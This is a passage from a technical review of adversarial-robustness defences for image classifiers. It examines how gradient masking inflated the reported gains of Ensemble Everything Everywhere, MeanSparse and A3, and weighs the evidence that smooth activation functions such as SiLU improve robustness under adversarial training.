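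The correction did not restore the original claim. Fort wrote that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when an attack respects the limit, and that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a weaker demonstration model from a public notebook. He ran his own adaptive attack on a self-ensemble of all 54 layers of the ResNet-152 and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He did not report the number of test images or the attack's settings. His figure is less than half of the 48% in the original paper, about half of the leaderboard's best at the time, and close to the upper end of the interval around the 14%.

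The remaining 11%, 14% or 20% robust accuracy could be real. Ordinary networks have almost none at 8/255, and a network that classifies blurred and noisy copies of an image might resist a few more perturbations. But all three figures are upper bounds, so the attacks could also have missed adversarial examples that exist.

Fort also questioned whether some of the successful attacks should count. In November 2024 he showed a lecture audience two images that his attack had altered within the limit and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. The model had classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, and the audience mostly chose the same wrong answers. At 32 × 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 may sometimes alter what a person sees. But the demonstration used two images and limited the possible answers, and he did not report how often the effect occurs. The effect also wouldn't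 improve the model's standing against others on the leaderboard, because they all face the same limit and some of the adversarial examples that count against them may look ambiguous to people as well.

The strongest claims, 78.13% on CIFAR-10 and 51.28% on CIFAR-100, are for the adversarially trained variants. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release those models, so Zhang and colleagues could not attack them, and nobody has directly refuted the figures. There is good reason to doubt them, though, because the variants keep the random input and CrossMax, the two parts that mask gradients in the version that failed. Their extra training also used FGSM, a one-step attack, and Tramèr and colleagues found in 2017 that training against such attacks can teach a network to mask its gradients. Adversarial training could still have given these networks some real robustness, perhaps more than the 11%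 and 14% measured without it.

Later work has not settled the matter. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented the defence as a poster at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that try to break published defences, lists the defence in a table. A third-party reproduction with downloadable weights, *self ensembling resnet152*, reports its training settings but no accuracy under attack. It used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, about three times the value Fort and Lakshminarayanan found best, so an attack on those weights might not show how the original models behave.

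## MeanSparse: a leaderboard record from an operator that blocks gradients

MeanSparse, an operator that Amini and colleagues proposed in 2024, is added to an adversarially trained network without changing its weights. It raised the record AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by between 1.6 and 2.6 points. RobustBench excludes random networks such as Ensemble Everything Everywhere, but it accepted MeanSparse because the operator is deterministic. Amini and colleagues acknowledged that the operator masks gradients but argued that the gain was still real. An attack with BPDA, which uses the real operator in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass, has since removed the whole gain on both CIFAR datasets.

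### A flat band around the mean

A convolutional layer produces many channels, each a grid of values that respond to one kind of feature. Before each activation function, MeanSparse compares every value a with the mean μ of its channel and replaces it with the mean if the two are close:

$$\mathrm{MS}(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

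Here σ is the channel's standard deviation and α is a threshold factor. μ and σ are fixed and do not depend on the image.

For a channel with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 0.35, an input of 0.2 becomes 0. Nearby inputs also become 0, so the slope there is zero and no gradient passes back. An input of 0.4 passes unchanged, with a slope of 1. At 0.35 the output jumps from 0 to 0.35.

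If the channel's values follow a normal distribution, 27% of them lie inside this band, but they account for only about 1% of the variance. This may be why the operator reduces accuracy on unaltered images so little. RobustBench lists the CIFAR-10 record network at 93.68% without the operator and 93.60% with it.

Amini and colleagues reasoned that small variations around the mean matter little to the classifier but help an attacker, so removing them should weaken the attack. The operator removes changes that stay inside the band, but it enlarges changes that cross the edge. If an attack raises a value from 0.34 to 0.36, the output moves from 0 to 0.36, 18 times as far as the input.

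A rough calculation shows how these two effects balance. Suppose an attack raises every value in the normally distributed channel by the same tiny amount. Without the operator, the average output rises by that amount. With it, the 72.6% of values outside the band still rise, the rest stay at 0, and a few cross an edge and jump by 0.35. The average output still rises 98.9% as much, so in this simplified case the operator removes about 1% of the attack's effect. About 27% of the remaining rise comes from the jumps, which the gradient misses because it contains only the slopes. Real attacks push different values in different directions through many layers, so the figures for a whole network could be quite different.

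### The case for a real gain

The first version of MeanSparse, in June 2024, set records of 72.08% on CIFAR-10 (from 71.07%) and 59.64% on ImageNet (from 59.56%). A later revision reported larger gains:

- 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10
- 42.67% to 44.78% on CIFAR-100
- 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet

Gains of this size are hard to get by other means. On CIFAR-10, the unmodified record network leads the next conventional network on the leaderboard by 2.1 points, but it is also deeper and twice as wide.

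Amini and colleagues offered two results to show that masking did not explain the whole gain. Accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, rose from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also designed an adaptive PGD attack and ran it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with a threshold factor of 0.20. The network kept 53.58% accuracy, compared with 51.56% without the operator.

Flat regions can mislead a search that relies on scores as well as one that relies on gradients, so the Square Attack result is not strong evidence of real robustness. Suppose a value sits at its mean of 0 and two different patches would each raise it by 0.2. In the unmodified network, the first patch improves the attack's score slightly, so the search keeps it and can then add the second. With MeanSparse and a threshold of 0.35, neither patch alone has any effect through this value, so the search may discard both, although together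 they would raise the value to 0.4, past the threshold. Square Attack is also usually the weakest part of AutoAttack on colour images, so its upper bound on robust accuracy is loose. The 2.9-point rise in robust accuracy under Square Attack could come from a less effective search.

The adaptive attack addresses the masking more directly, but it was a form of PGD, which can overstate accuracy by a few points even on ordinary adversarially trained networks. So it could easily overstate one network's accuracy by 2 points more than the other's. The test also used a small network, and the threshold factor of 0.20 would put only 16% of normally distributed values inside the band. Neither test ran on the CIFAR-10 record networks, since those keep more than 70% accuracy even against the full AutoAttack.

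### The BPDA results

MeanSparse is easy to attack with BPDA. Unlike k-WTA, it has an obvious smooth approximation, the identity function, which never differs from it by more than ασ. Using the identity in the backward pass lets gradients through for every value, including those inside the band.

By April 2026, RobustBench listed results from both versions of APGD with BPDA for two MeanSparse networks on its CIFAR-10 list and one on its CIFAR-100 list:

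| Dataset | Network | Unmodified, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA | Gain after BPDA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | −0.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | −2.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% | −0.42 |

All three networks did worse with the operator than without it. AutoAttack had overstated their accuracy with it by at least 2.2, 3.1 and 2.5 points, more than the gain in each case. It is unlikely to have overstated the unmodified networks' accuracy by that much. On the unmodified CIFAR-100 network, MALT, an outside attack, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points more than AutoAttack.

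The small negative differences of −0.61 and −0.42 points are weaker evidence that MeanSparse does harm, since they are net losses of 61 and 42 images out of 10,000. The loss of 213 images on the RaWideResNet is harder to attribute to chance, and the jumps at the edges of the band could explain it. A stronger attack might increase all three losses.

RobustBench ranks models by their best known accuracy, so these results changed the rankings. By AutoAttack accuracy alone, MeanSparse models would rank first and third on CIFAR-10 and first on CIFAR-100. In April 2026 they ranked second and seventh on CIFAR-10 and second on CIFAR-100, each below the network it was built from.

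The list also has a column for models whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable. RobustBench flags a neural ODE network and a k-WTA network there, but neither of the MeanSparse models. This fits the way AutoAttack's automatic checks work, since MeanSparse has no randomness or optimisation loop, and because it blocks only some of the values, the gradient at the start of the search is not zero. Croce and colleagues' entry conditions, which require gradients to be non-zero in general, do not exclude it either. Conventional improvements to APGD did not expose the problem. Al-Najjar and Jelasity gained an extra 0.20 points on a MeanSparse network, about a tenth of what BPDA achieved on the networks in the table.

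The ImageNet record of 62.12% was also measured with AutoAttack, so it has the same weakness. If AutoAttack overstated it by as much as it overstated the CIFAR results, the true change in robust accuracy would be between a gain of about 0.4 points and a loss of about 0.6. But the operator could behave differently on another dataset and network, so only a BPDA attack on the ImageNet model itself can show whether robustness improved.

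The 2-point gain on the ResNet-18 also remains unexplained. It could come from the weaker attack, the smaller network or the lower threshold factor. Running targeted APGD with BPDA on the ResNet-18, without the operator and with it at several threshold factors, would help separate these explanations. If the gain grows as the band widens under ordinary APGD but there is no gain under BPDA, the operator only masks gradients.

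A transfer attack from the unmodified network, which shares every weight with the modified one, would be a useful second check. RobustBench does not attribute any MeanSparse result to such an attack, but it does attribute one for the neural ODE layer of Kang and colleagues, which was added to a trained WideResNet-70-16. The layer seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 66.58% to 71.28%, but transferred APGD examples reduced the accuracy with the layer to 64.20%.

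### A3, a module with a soft mask

A3, the activation-rescaling module from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, is also meant to suppress harmful signals. Unlike MeanSparse, it is part of the network during adversarial training. Its designers knew that k-WTA had masked gradients by keeping only the largest values, so they built A3 entirely from differentiable operations.

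In a ResNet-18, A3 sits after the last block. It averages each channel over the image, multiplies the averages by a learned matrix to get a score q for each channel, and turns q into a mask value m between 0 and 1. The published formula simplifies to

$$m = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + g_1 - g_2)/0.1}}$$

where g₁ and g₂ are random numbers. Next, A3 adds up the absolute activations over all channels (s₁) and over the channels that the mask selects (s₂). From these it calculates f = ln(1 + s₂)/ln(1 + s₁), and it multiplies each channel by

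$$1 - \left[f m + (1-f)(1-m)\right]$$

Suppose s₁ is 1,000 and s₂ is 500. Then f is 0.90, so A3 multiplies the selected channels by 0.10 and the others by 0.90. Replacing the outer minus sign with a plus amplifies the channels instead. During training, extra loss terms push the amplified version to do worse than the attenuated one. At test time the network uses only the attenuated version.

A differentiable mask can still give an attack very little information. With the random numbers set to zero, a channel with q = 1 has m = 0.99995, and the slope of m with respect to q is about 0.0005. At q = 2 the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Lowering q from 1 to −1 would change the channel's multiplier from about 0.1 to about 0.9, but the gradient at q = 1 barely reflects this change. The mask is therefore almost a step function, like the edge of the band in MeanSparse. Gradients still flow through the activations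 that A3 multiplies, so the masking can only be partial.

The strongest evidence on A3 comes from switching the module off in a trained network. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for ResNet-18 networks with standard adversarial training. CAS and CIFS are older modules that suppress channels.

| Network | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 47.51% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
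| With CAS | 48.93% | 50.20% | 43.40% |
| With CIFS | 49.45% | 49.06% | 43.65% |
| Trained with A3, module off | 48.87% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Trained with A3, module on | 57.01% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

Switching the module on adds 8.1 points under PGD but only 0.7 under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Most of the module's apparent benefit at test time therefore comes from making PGD less effective. Similarly, CAS and CIFS are more accurate than the plain network under PGD but less accurate under AutoAttack.

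Moving A3 from after the last block to after the first barely changed accuracy under AutoAttack, from the 47.28% in the table to 47.02%. Under 20-step PGD, the same move lowered accuracy from 58.66% to 52.12%. The later position's 6.5-point advantage under PGD therefore almost disappears under the stronger attack.

Lower confidence may explain much of this. Only pooling and the final linear layer follow the last block, so attenuating the activations there tends to shrink the logits. On images misclassified under 100-step PGD, average confidence was 43.78% with A3 and 63.77% for the plain network. Less confident predictions spread the cross-entropy gradient over several wrong classes instead of concentrating it on the closest competing class. Ma and colleagues found a comparable effect with label smoothing.

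A3's designers plotted accuracy against PGD steps and ε, and checked that Square Attack was the weakest of AutoAttack's four parts. They also took the steady gap between the PGD curves with and without A3 as a sign of a stable improvement, but a module that weakened PGD by a similar amount at every setting would produce the same gap. In the table, the A3 network is 9.5 points more accurate than the plain one under PGD and 3.0 points more accurate under AutoAttack, so about two thirds of the gain disappears with the stronger attack.

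Part of the remaining 3.0 points may also come from gradient masking, since the evaluation includes no BPDA, EOT or transfer attack. BPDA could use the real mask in the forward pass and a softer one in the backward pass, for instance by dividing by 1 instead of 0.1, much as Brendel and Bethge reduced the gain of saturated sigmoids. The attack could also take its gradient from the network with the module off, which shares all the other weights. The designers do not state whether the random numbers g₁ and g₂ stay on at test time. If they do, a channel with q = 1 would have a mask value below one half in about 27% of runs, and the attack would need EOT.

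These tests could change the 0.6 points that the module adds at test time. The other 2.4 points of the AutoAttack gain remain with the module off, when the network is an ordinary ResNet-18. Its accuracy is then 2.2 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, compared with 3.2 points for the plain network, so there is no sign of extra masking. That part of the gain looks real, but it comes from training with A3 and its extra loss terms.

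## Smooth activation functions in adversarial training

A3 helped mainly through training, and Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) made a similar case for activation functions in *Smooth Adversarial Training*. They argued that ReLU's poor gradients weaken both the training attack and the weight updates in adversarial training, and that replacing ReLU with a smooth function makes the network more robust. Unlike in the k-WTA case, the ordinary ReLU network would have the poorer gradients.

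### The corner in ReLU

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. Xie and colleagues call an activation function smooth if its slope has no jumps. The table compares ReLU with three of the smooth functions they tried. σ is the sigmoid, and Φ and φ are the standard normal cumulative distribution function and density.

| Function | Formula | Slope | Slope at −0.1 | Slope at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
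| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Parametric softplus (α = 10) | ln(1 + e^(αx))/α | σ(αx) | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| SiLU, also called Swish | xσ(x) | σ(x) + xσ(x)(1 − σ(x)) | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| GELU | xΦ(x) | Φ(x) + xφ(x) | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Suppose a unit's input is −0.02 and an attack could raise it to 0.08. ReLU's output would rise by 0.08, an average slope of 0.8. But its slope at −0.02 is zero, so a one-step attack gets no gradient through this unit. Parametric softplus has a slope of 0.45 there. The problem is smaller for an attack with many small steps, because other changes to the image may push the input past zero, and the next gradient then includes the unit.

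### Smoothing only the backward pass

Xie and colleagues first separated the quality of the gradients from the choice of activation function. They kept ReLU in every forward pass and used the slope of parametric softplus in some of the backward passes, which is BPDA applied during training. Adversarial training uses one kind of backward pass to compute the change to the image and another to compute the update to the weights, and they smoothed each separately.

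The network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The training attack was a single PGD step of size 4/255 from a random start, with ε = 4/255. The test attack was PGD with 200 steps of size 1/255 and the same ε.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Unaltered images | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
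| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four finished networks are ordinary ReLU networks, so the gain of 3.9 points can't come from a new activation function interfering with the test attack. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a real gain than a plain comparison of two activation functions. Masking is still possible, because training against a one-step attack can itself cause it. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, warn that training with fewer than seven attack steps often causes masking unless researchers take special care. Two hundred steps of PGD should reveal severe masking of this kind, but might miss masking that adds only a point or two to measured robustness.

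Xie and colleagues also tested whether more computation could compensate for ReLU's gradients. Training the ReLU network against two PGD steps instead of one raised its robust accuracy by 0.6 points. Training for 200 epochs instead of 100 raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points. They concluded that a longer attack can compensate for ReLU's gradients in the first backward pass, but longer training cannot do so in the second. They tried only one extra attack step, so the ten-step attacks common on CIFAR-10 may close more of the gap.

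### The ImageNet gain

The gains were larger when the forward pass also used smooth functions. Parametric softplus reached 38.7% and SiLU reached 42.3%, 9.3 points above ReLU. SiLU was also 0.9 points more accurate than ReLU on unaltered images. Smoothing only the slope, as in the backward-pass experiment, accounts for 3.9 of the 9.3 points. Using parametric softplus in the forward pass adds 1.8, and switching from parametric softplus to SiLU adds the remaining 3.6.

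Two further experiments support the idea that the corner itself does harm. Xie and colleagues designed SmoothReLU to be exactly zero for negative inputs, like ReLU, and it reached 40.3% robust accuracy. This suggests that the gain doesn't depend on SiLU's small negative outputs. The other experiment used ELU, which is x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. Its slope just below zero is α, so the function is smooth only at α = 1. Raising α from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. CELU, a version of ELU with a continuous slope at every α, lost only 0.5 points over the same range.

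"Smooth Adversarial Training" reports checks for gradient masking in its SiLU network. Accuracy was 48.7% with 5 PGD steps, 43.7% with 10, 42.7% with 50 and 42.3% with 200, so the attack had nearly stopped improving. Doubling ε to 8/255 lowered accuracy by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 the network failed completely. These results rule out a broken attack, but a stronger one could still lower accuracy by a few points.

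The paper's record result is harder to interpret. An EfficientNet-L1 with SiLU reached 58.6%, compared with 47.0% for the previous best model, a ResNet-152. But the ResNet-152 already used a smooth function, softplus, so the 11.6-point difference comes from a better architecture, a different smooth function and a longer training recipe. A fairer comparison is between a ResNet-152 with ReLU, which reached 39.4%, and the much shallower ResNet-50 with SiLU, which reached 42.3%.

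### Attacks on the ReLU baseline

If ReLU's gradients are poor enough to weaken training, they may also weaken the attack used to test the ReLU network. The test would then overstate the ReLU network's robustness more than the smooth network's, and the measured gain from the smooth activation would be smaller than the true one.

Xie and colleagues measured this effect for a one-step attack. When the attack used the smooth slope in its backward pass, the accuracy of a ReLU network with ordinary training fell from 16.9% to 12.9%, and that of an adversarially trained one fell from 48.7% to 48.0%. So the ordinary one-step attack missed adversarial examples for at least 0.7% of images on the adversarially trained network. The corner probably causes a 200-step attack to miss fewer, and the gradient-free attack of Uesato and colleagues barely improved on PGD for a standard adversarially trained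 network on CIFAR-10. The true gain from SiLU on ImageNet could therefore be slightly more than 9.3 points, but this effect is unlikely to add as much as a point.

The ImageNet gain could also be overstated, because the 200-step PGD attack used cross-entropy and Xie and colleagues did not give AutoAttack results for the two networks. Masking would explain the whole gain only if PGD overstated the SiLU network's accuracy by 9 points more than the ReLU network's, which seems very unlikely for a function whose slope is defined everywhere. An error of one or two points in either direction is plausible.

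Xie and colleagues used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, where they trained ResNet-18 networks against one PGD step at 8/255. Softplus improved robust accuracy over ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7. SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did significantly worse than ReLU, as did ELU. Their training error was also higher than ReLU's, by 4.1 points for SiLU and 10.6 for ELU. These networks had trouble fitting the data, so masking does not explain their lower robustness. Xie and colleagues suspected the training settings.

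### SiLU against ReLU in other studies

Several groups have since trained the same network with both functions, most of them with ten attack steps instead of one. Besides Gowal and colleagues, they include Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*; Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*; and, most recently, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. All the results are at ε = 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

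| Study | Network and training data | Test attack | ReLU | SiLU minus ReLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | APGD and a targeted attack | 50.80% | +0.80 |
| Gowal and colleagues | The same, with 500,000 extra images | APGD and a targeted attack | 58.41% | +1.13 |
| Singla and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 51.06% | −1.65 |
| Singla and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | PGD, 20 steps | 25.91% | −0.09 |
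| Dai and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 44.58% | +2.20 |
| Dai and colleagues | The same, with 6 million synthetic images | AutoAttack | 53.67% | +0.40 |
| Dai and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 45.98% | +1.53 |
| Dai and colleagues | The same, with 6 million synthetic images | AutoAttack | 59.27% | −4.17 |
| Yu and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 51.37% | −3.29 |

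None of these gains is close to the 9.3 points on ImageNet, and ReLU is better in four of the nine rows. GELU's advantage is also inconsistent. Yu and colleagues measured a gain of 0.3 points over ReLU, while Singla and colleagues found a loss of 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and a gain of 0.4 on CIFAR-100. In another ResNet-18 comparison, accuracy under APGD was 47.77% with ReLU, 48.54% with SiLU and 49.12% with GELU. These figures probably come from the baselines in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which tested its operator with several activation functions.

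Differences of this size are not far above the noise between training runs. Gowal and colleagues trained their ReLU baseline ten times and report 50.80 ± 0.23%. If 0.23 is the standard deviation, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, and a gain of 0.8 points is about two and a half times that. They also trained two models for each of the other settings and kept the one that did better on separate validation images, which could favour SiLU by about 0.1 points. SiLU's gain is probably real in their setup. However, they found no consistent advantage for other smooth functions, whose ranking changed when they added data, and concluded that ReLU remains a good choice.

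The training recipe matters more than the activation function. Without extra data, a WideResNet-28-10 with ReLU reaches 45.98% robust accuracy when trained by Dai and colleagues and 50.80% when trained by Gowal and colleagues. Both groups used the same dataset, and their attacks are about equally strong, since Gowal and colleagues' set of attacks agreed with AutoAttack to within 0.06 points on two models. The 4.8-point difference must therefore come from training, and it is larger than any gain from SiLU in the table.

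Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, is one likely reason that results for smooth activation functions differ. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang et al., 2020) found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. Its comparison of activation functions on a ResNet-18 used a tenth of the usual weight decay for ELU and three others, because these did much worse with the usual value. Under ten-step PGD, softplus reached 54.30%, ReLU 53.58% and GELU 52.21%. The 0.7-point gap between softplus and ReLU is too small to settle with that attack, because AutoAttack lowered the same ReLU network to 48.51%. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), the results for smooth functions again depended on weight decay, and SiLU gained a meaningful lead over ReLU only under more advanced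 forms of adversarial training.

### Gains that early stopping also provides

Adversarial training has a problem called robust overfitting. After a certain point, further training keeps raising robust accuracy on the training images but lowers it on the test images. Researchers usually deal with this by early stopping, keeping the version of the network that did best on separate validation images.

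Singla and colleagues found that networks overfit much less when their activation function is smooth and bends gently. On CIFAR-100, after 200 epochs, a ResNet-18 had 18.81% robust accuracy with ReLU and 24.29% with SiLU. Early stopping raised these figures to 25.91% for ReLU and 25.82% for SiLU. The 5.5-point gain at the end of training is real, but early stopping gives the ReLU network the same benefit, so comparing only the final networks would overstate the advantage of SiLU.

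They measured the sharpness of the bend by the largest second derivative of the activation function, which they call its curvature. For a simple two-layer network with one output, they connected this to the size of the change an attacker needs. If c is the margin by which the network classifies the image correctly, g the gradient of the output with respect to the image and ν the output's largest curvature, the smallest successful change δ satisfies

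$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}} - 1\right)$$

With c and ‖g‖ both 1, the attacker needs a change of at least about 1 when ν is close to zero, 0.73 when ν = 1 and 0.36 when ν = 10, so a more sharply curved network could be easier to fool. The formula assumes that the network is nearly quadratic around the image, and Singla and colleagues offered it as intuition, not as a proof about real networks.

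Their experiments gave a mixed result. They used the function xσ(βx), which is SiLU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Its largest second derivative is β/2. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD at the end of training:

| β | Largest second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00% | 45.24% |
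| 1 (SiLU) | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.65% | 49.60% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00% | 49.92% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20% | 50.63% |
| ReLU | No limit | 82.46% | 49.25% |

A smoother activation function narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, as predicted, but mostly by lowering training accuracy. Test accuracy was highest at β = 10, where the gap was widest. With early stopping, that network was only 0.33 points more robust than the ReLU network.

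Leaky ReLU also reduced overfitting, although it is not smooth. It has a corner at zero like ReLU, but its slope for negative inputs is k instead of 0. With k = 0.5, the gap between training and test images was 4.0 points, compared with 33.0 for ReLU in the same experiment, while test accuracy was slightly lower. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a factor of 15, but very wide ReLU networks reached the SiLU networks' lowest error. Singla and colleagues concluded that gently curved functions may not help wide networks.

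### Letting the network choose the shape

Dai and colleagues let training set the shape of the activation function. Their main proposal, PSSiLU, has two learned parameters that all layers share:

$$\mathrm{PSSiLU}(x) = \frac{x\,(\sigma(\alpha x) - \beta)}{1-\beta}$$

α controls how sharply the function bends, and β raises the output for negative inputs. PSiLU is the version with β fixed at zero.

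To choose these features, they varied the shape of several activation functions in networks with standard training. For each network, they measured the smallest perturbation that four-step PGD needed to fool it and its accuracy under Square Attack with 1,000 queries. The two measures rose and fell together, which they took as evidence against masking. This check is useful because Square Attack uses no gradients, but it covers only weak attacks on networks with almost no robustness. For the adversarially trained networks, the evidence against masking comes from AutoAttack.

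Without extra data, PSSiLU beat ReLU by 0.1 points on a ResNet-18 and 2.3 points on a WideResNet-28-10. With 6 million synthetic images, the gains were 4.5 and 2.7 points. Dai and colleagues attributed the difference to overfitting, because the learned functions fitted the training images better than fixed ones but needed more data to do well on test images. The best network reached 61.96%, a RobustBench record for its category in 2021. Later entries with the same architecture score higher, so the score is now useful only for comparison with ReLU under the same recipe.

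The learned values make it harder to attribute the gain to the function's shape. Training pushed β to zero, which turns PSSiLU into PSiLU, but the networks trained with PSSiLU and the synthetic images were 3.0 and 1.6 points more robust than those trained with PSiLU from the start. The finished networks used the same activation function, though α may have differed. Dai and colleagues inferred that the extra parameter helps training find better weights.

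Learning α does not add to what the network can represent either, because PSiLU is only a rescaled SiLU:

$$\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha x)$$

A SiLU network can compute the same function as a PSiLU network with α = 14 if the values entering each activation are multiplied by 14 and the weights that follow are divided by 14. The two networks then have the same true robust accuracy. This also works through the skip connections of a ResNet if all layers share one α. Changing α can therefore affect robustness only through training, where the starting weights, learning rate and weight decay make some scales easier to reach than others. This would also explain why the comparison between SiLU and ReLU changes with weight decay, which limits the weights a SiLU network would need to approximate a sharper bend.

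### The largest second derivative

Yu and colleagues studied how sharply activation functions bend, using three related families. The first is parametric softplus. Multiplying its derivative by x gives the second, PSiLU, and multiplying PSiLU's derivative by x gives the third. In all three families, the second derivative is largest at x = 0, where it equals α/4 in the first, α/2 in the second and α in the third.

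They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for every whole number α from 1 to 50 in each family, using DAJAT, a form of adversarial training built around data augmentation. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The three families gave different curves of accuracy against α, but nearly the same curve of accuracy against the largest second derivative where that derivative was below 15.

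Robust accuracy rose until the second derivative reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined, most steeply in the third family. The same range was best in the other combinations they tried, which included WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100, and the training methods TRADES and DKL. The table gives their ResNet-18 results for CIFAR-10 with DAJAT. The last three rows show the three families at a second derivative of 7.

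| Function | Largest second derivative | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No limit | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| Leaky ReLU (k = 0.01) | No limit | 84.52% | 51.24% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Parametric softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| PSiLU, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| Third family, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

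The tuned functions beat ReLU by 3.1 to 3.4 points and also did better on unaltered images. Yu and colleagues trained each combination only once, but that matters less here than in most comparisons because neighbouring values of α gave similar results and the three families agree to within 0.3 points. If the researchers chose the value 7 by its test accuracy, that would still exaggerate the gain a little.

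The largest second derivative only partly explains the results in the table. ELU has the highest value among the fixed smooth functions but the lowest robust accuracy. For strongly negative inputs, its output settles at −1, while the outputs of the others return to zero. The second derivative also depends on the scale of the inputs, so by the identity above, the best range of 4 to 10 applies to these networks with their usual normalisation and weight decay and may not hold for another training recipe.

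Yu and colleagues rely on AutoAttack to guard against masking, treating it as a standard, reliable measure. They report one combined figure for each network, without the separate results that revealed masking in the denoising front end. Masking still seems unlikely, because the activation functions are deterministic and smooth, and parametric softplus at α = 28 never differs from ReLU by more than 0.025. Its slope also changes more gradually than ReLU's, so PGD should work at least as well on it.

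This closeness to ReLU would make a direct test easy. Researchers could take the network trained with α = 28, replace its activation with ReLU without changing the weights, and attack both versions with AutoAttack. If the ReLU version kept about 54% accuracy, the gain would come from the learned weights. Since the two versions share weights, researchers could also test each version on adversarial examples made against the other.

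Yu and colleagues' explanation for the best range is less secure than the range itself. They link the bend of the activation to the sharpness of the training loss, meaning how fast the loss changes when the weights change, because earlier work associates sharp minima with poor results on new data. For a weight w that connects input x_j to a hidden unit in a network with one hidden layer, they derive

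$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2} = \left(v\,s'(z)\,x_j\right)^2 + (f-y)\,v\,s''(z)\,x_j^2$$

Here s is the activation function, z the unit's input, v the unit's outgoing weight, f the network's output and y the target. The last term contains the second derivative s″, so a sharper bend in s can change the sharpness of the loss. But that term can be positive or negative, so the formula alone does not predict a best range.

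They found that sharpness was lowest between 4 and 10, the same range in which robustness peaked, but they measured it on networks with ordinary training, not on the adversarially trained ones. This measure of sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a layer's incoming weights by 14 and dividing the outgoing ones by 14 can leave the network's output unchanged, but it divides the second derivatives for the incoming weights by 196, so two networks that classify every image identically can differ greatly in sharpness. Their other explanation, that a gentle bend limits what the network can express, conflicts with the rescaling identity, although a gentle bend may well make some solutions harder to reach in training.

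### How much of the gain belongs to the activation

Two kinds of experiment suggest that the gain is real. In Xie and colleagues' backward-pass test, networks that used ReLU at test time gained 3.9 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, networks whose activation functions had a tuned bend beat ReLU under AutoAttack by 2.3 to 4.5 points in three of Dai and colleagues' four settings, and by about 3 points in Yu and colleagues' experiments. These gains don't look like the masked gains from k-WTA or MeanSparse, because the smooth functions don't block the gradient and the attacks that exposed those two methods would have little to correct.

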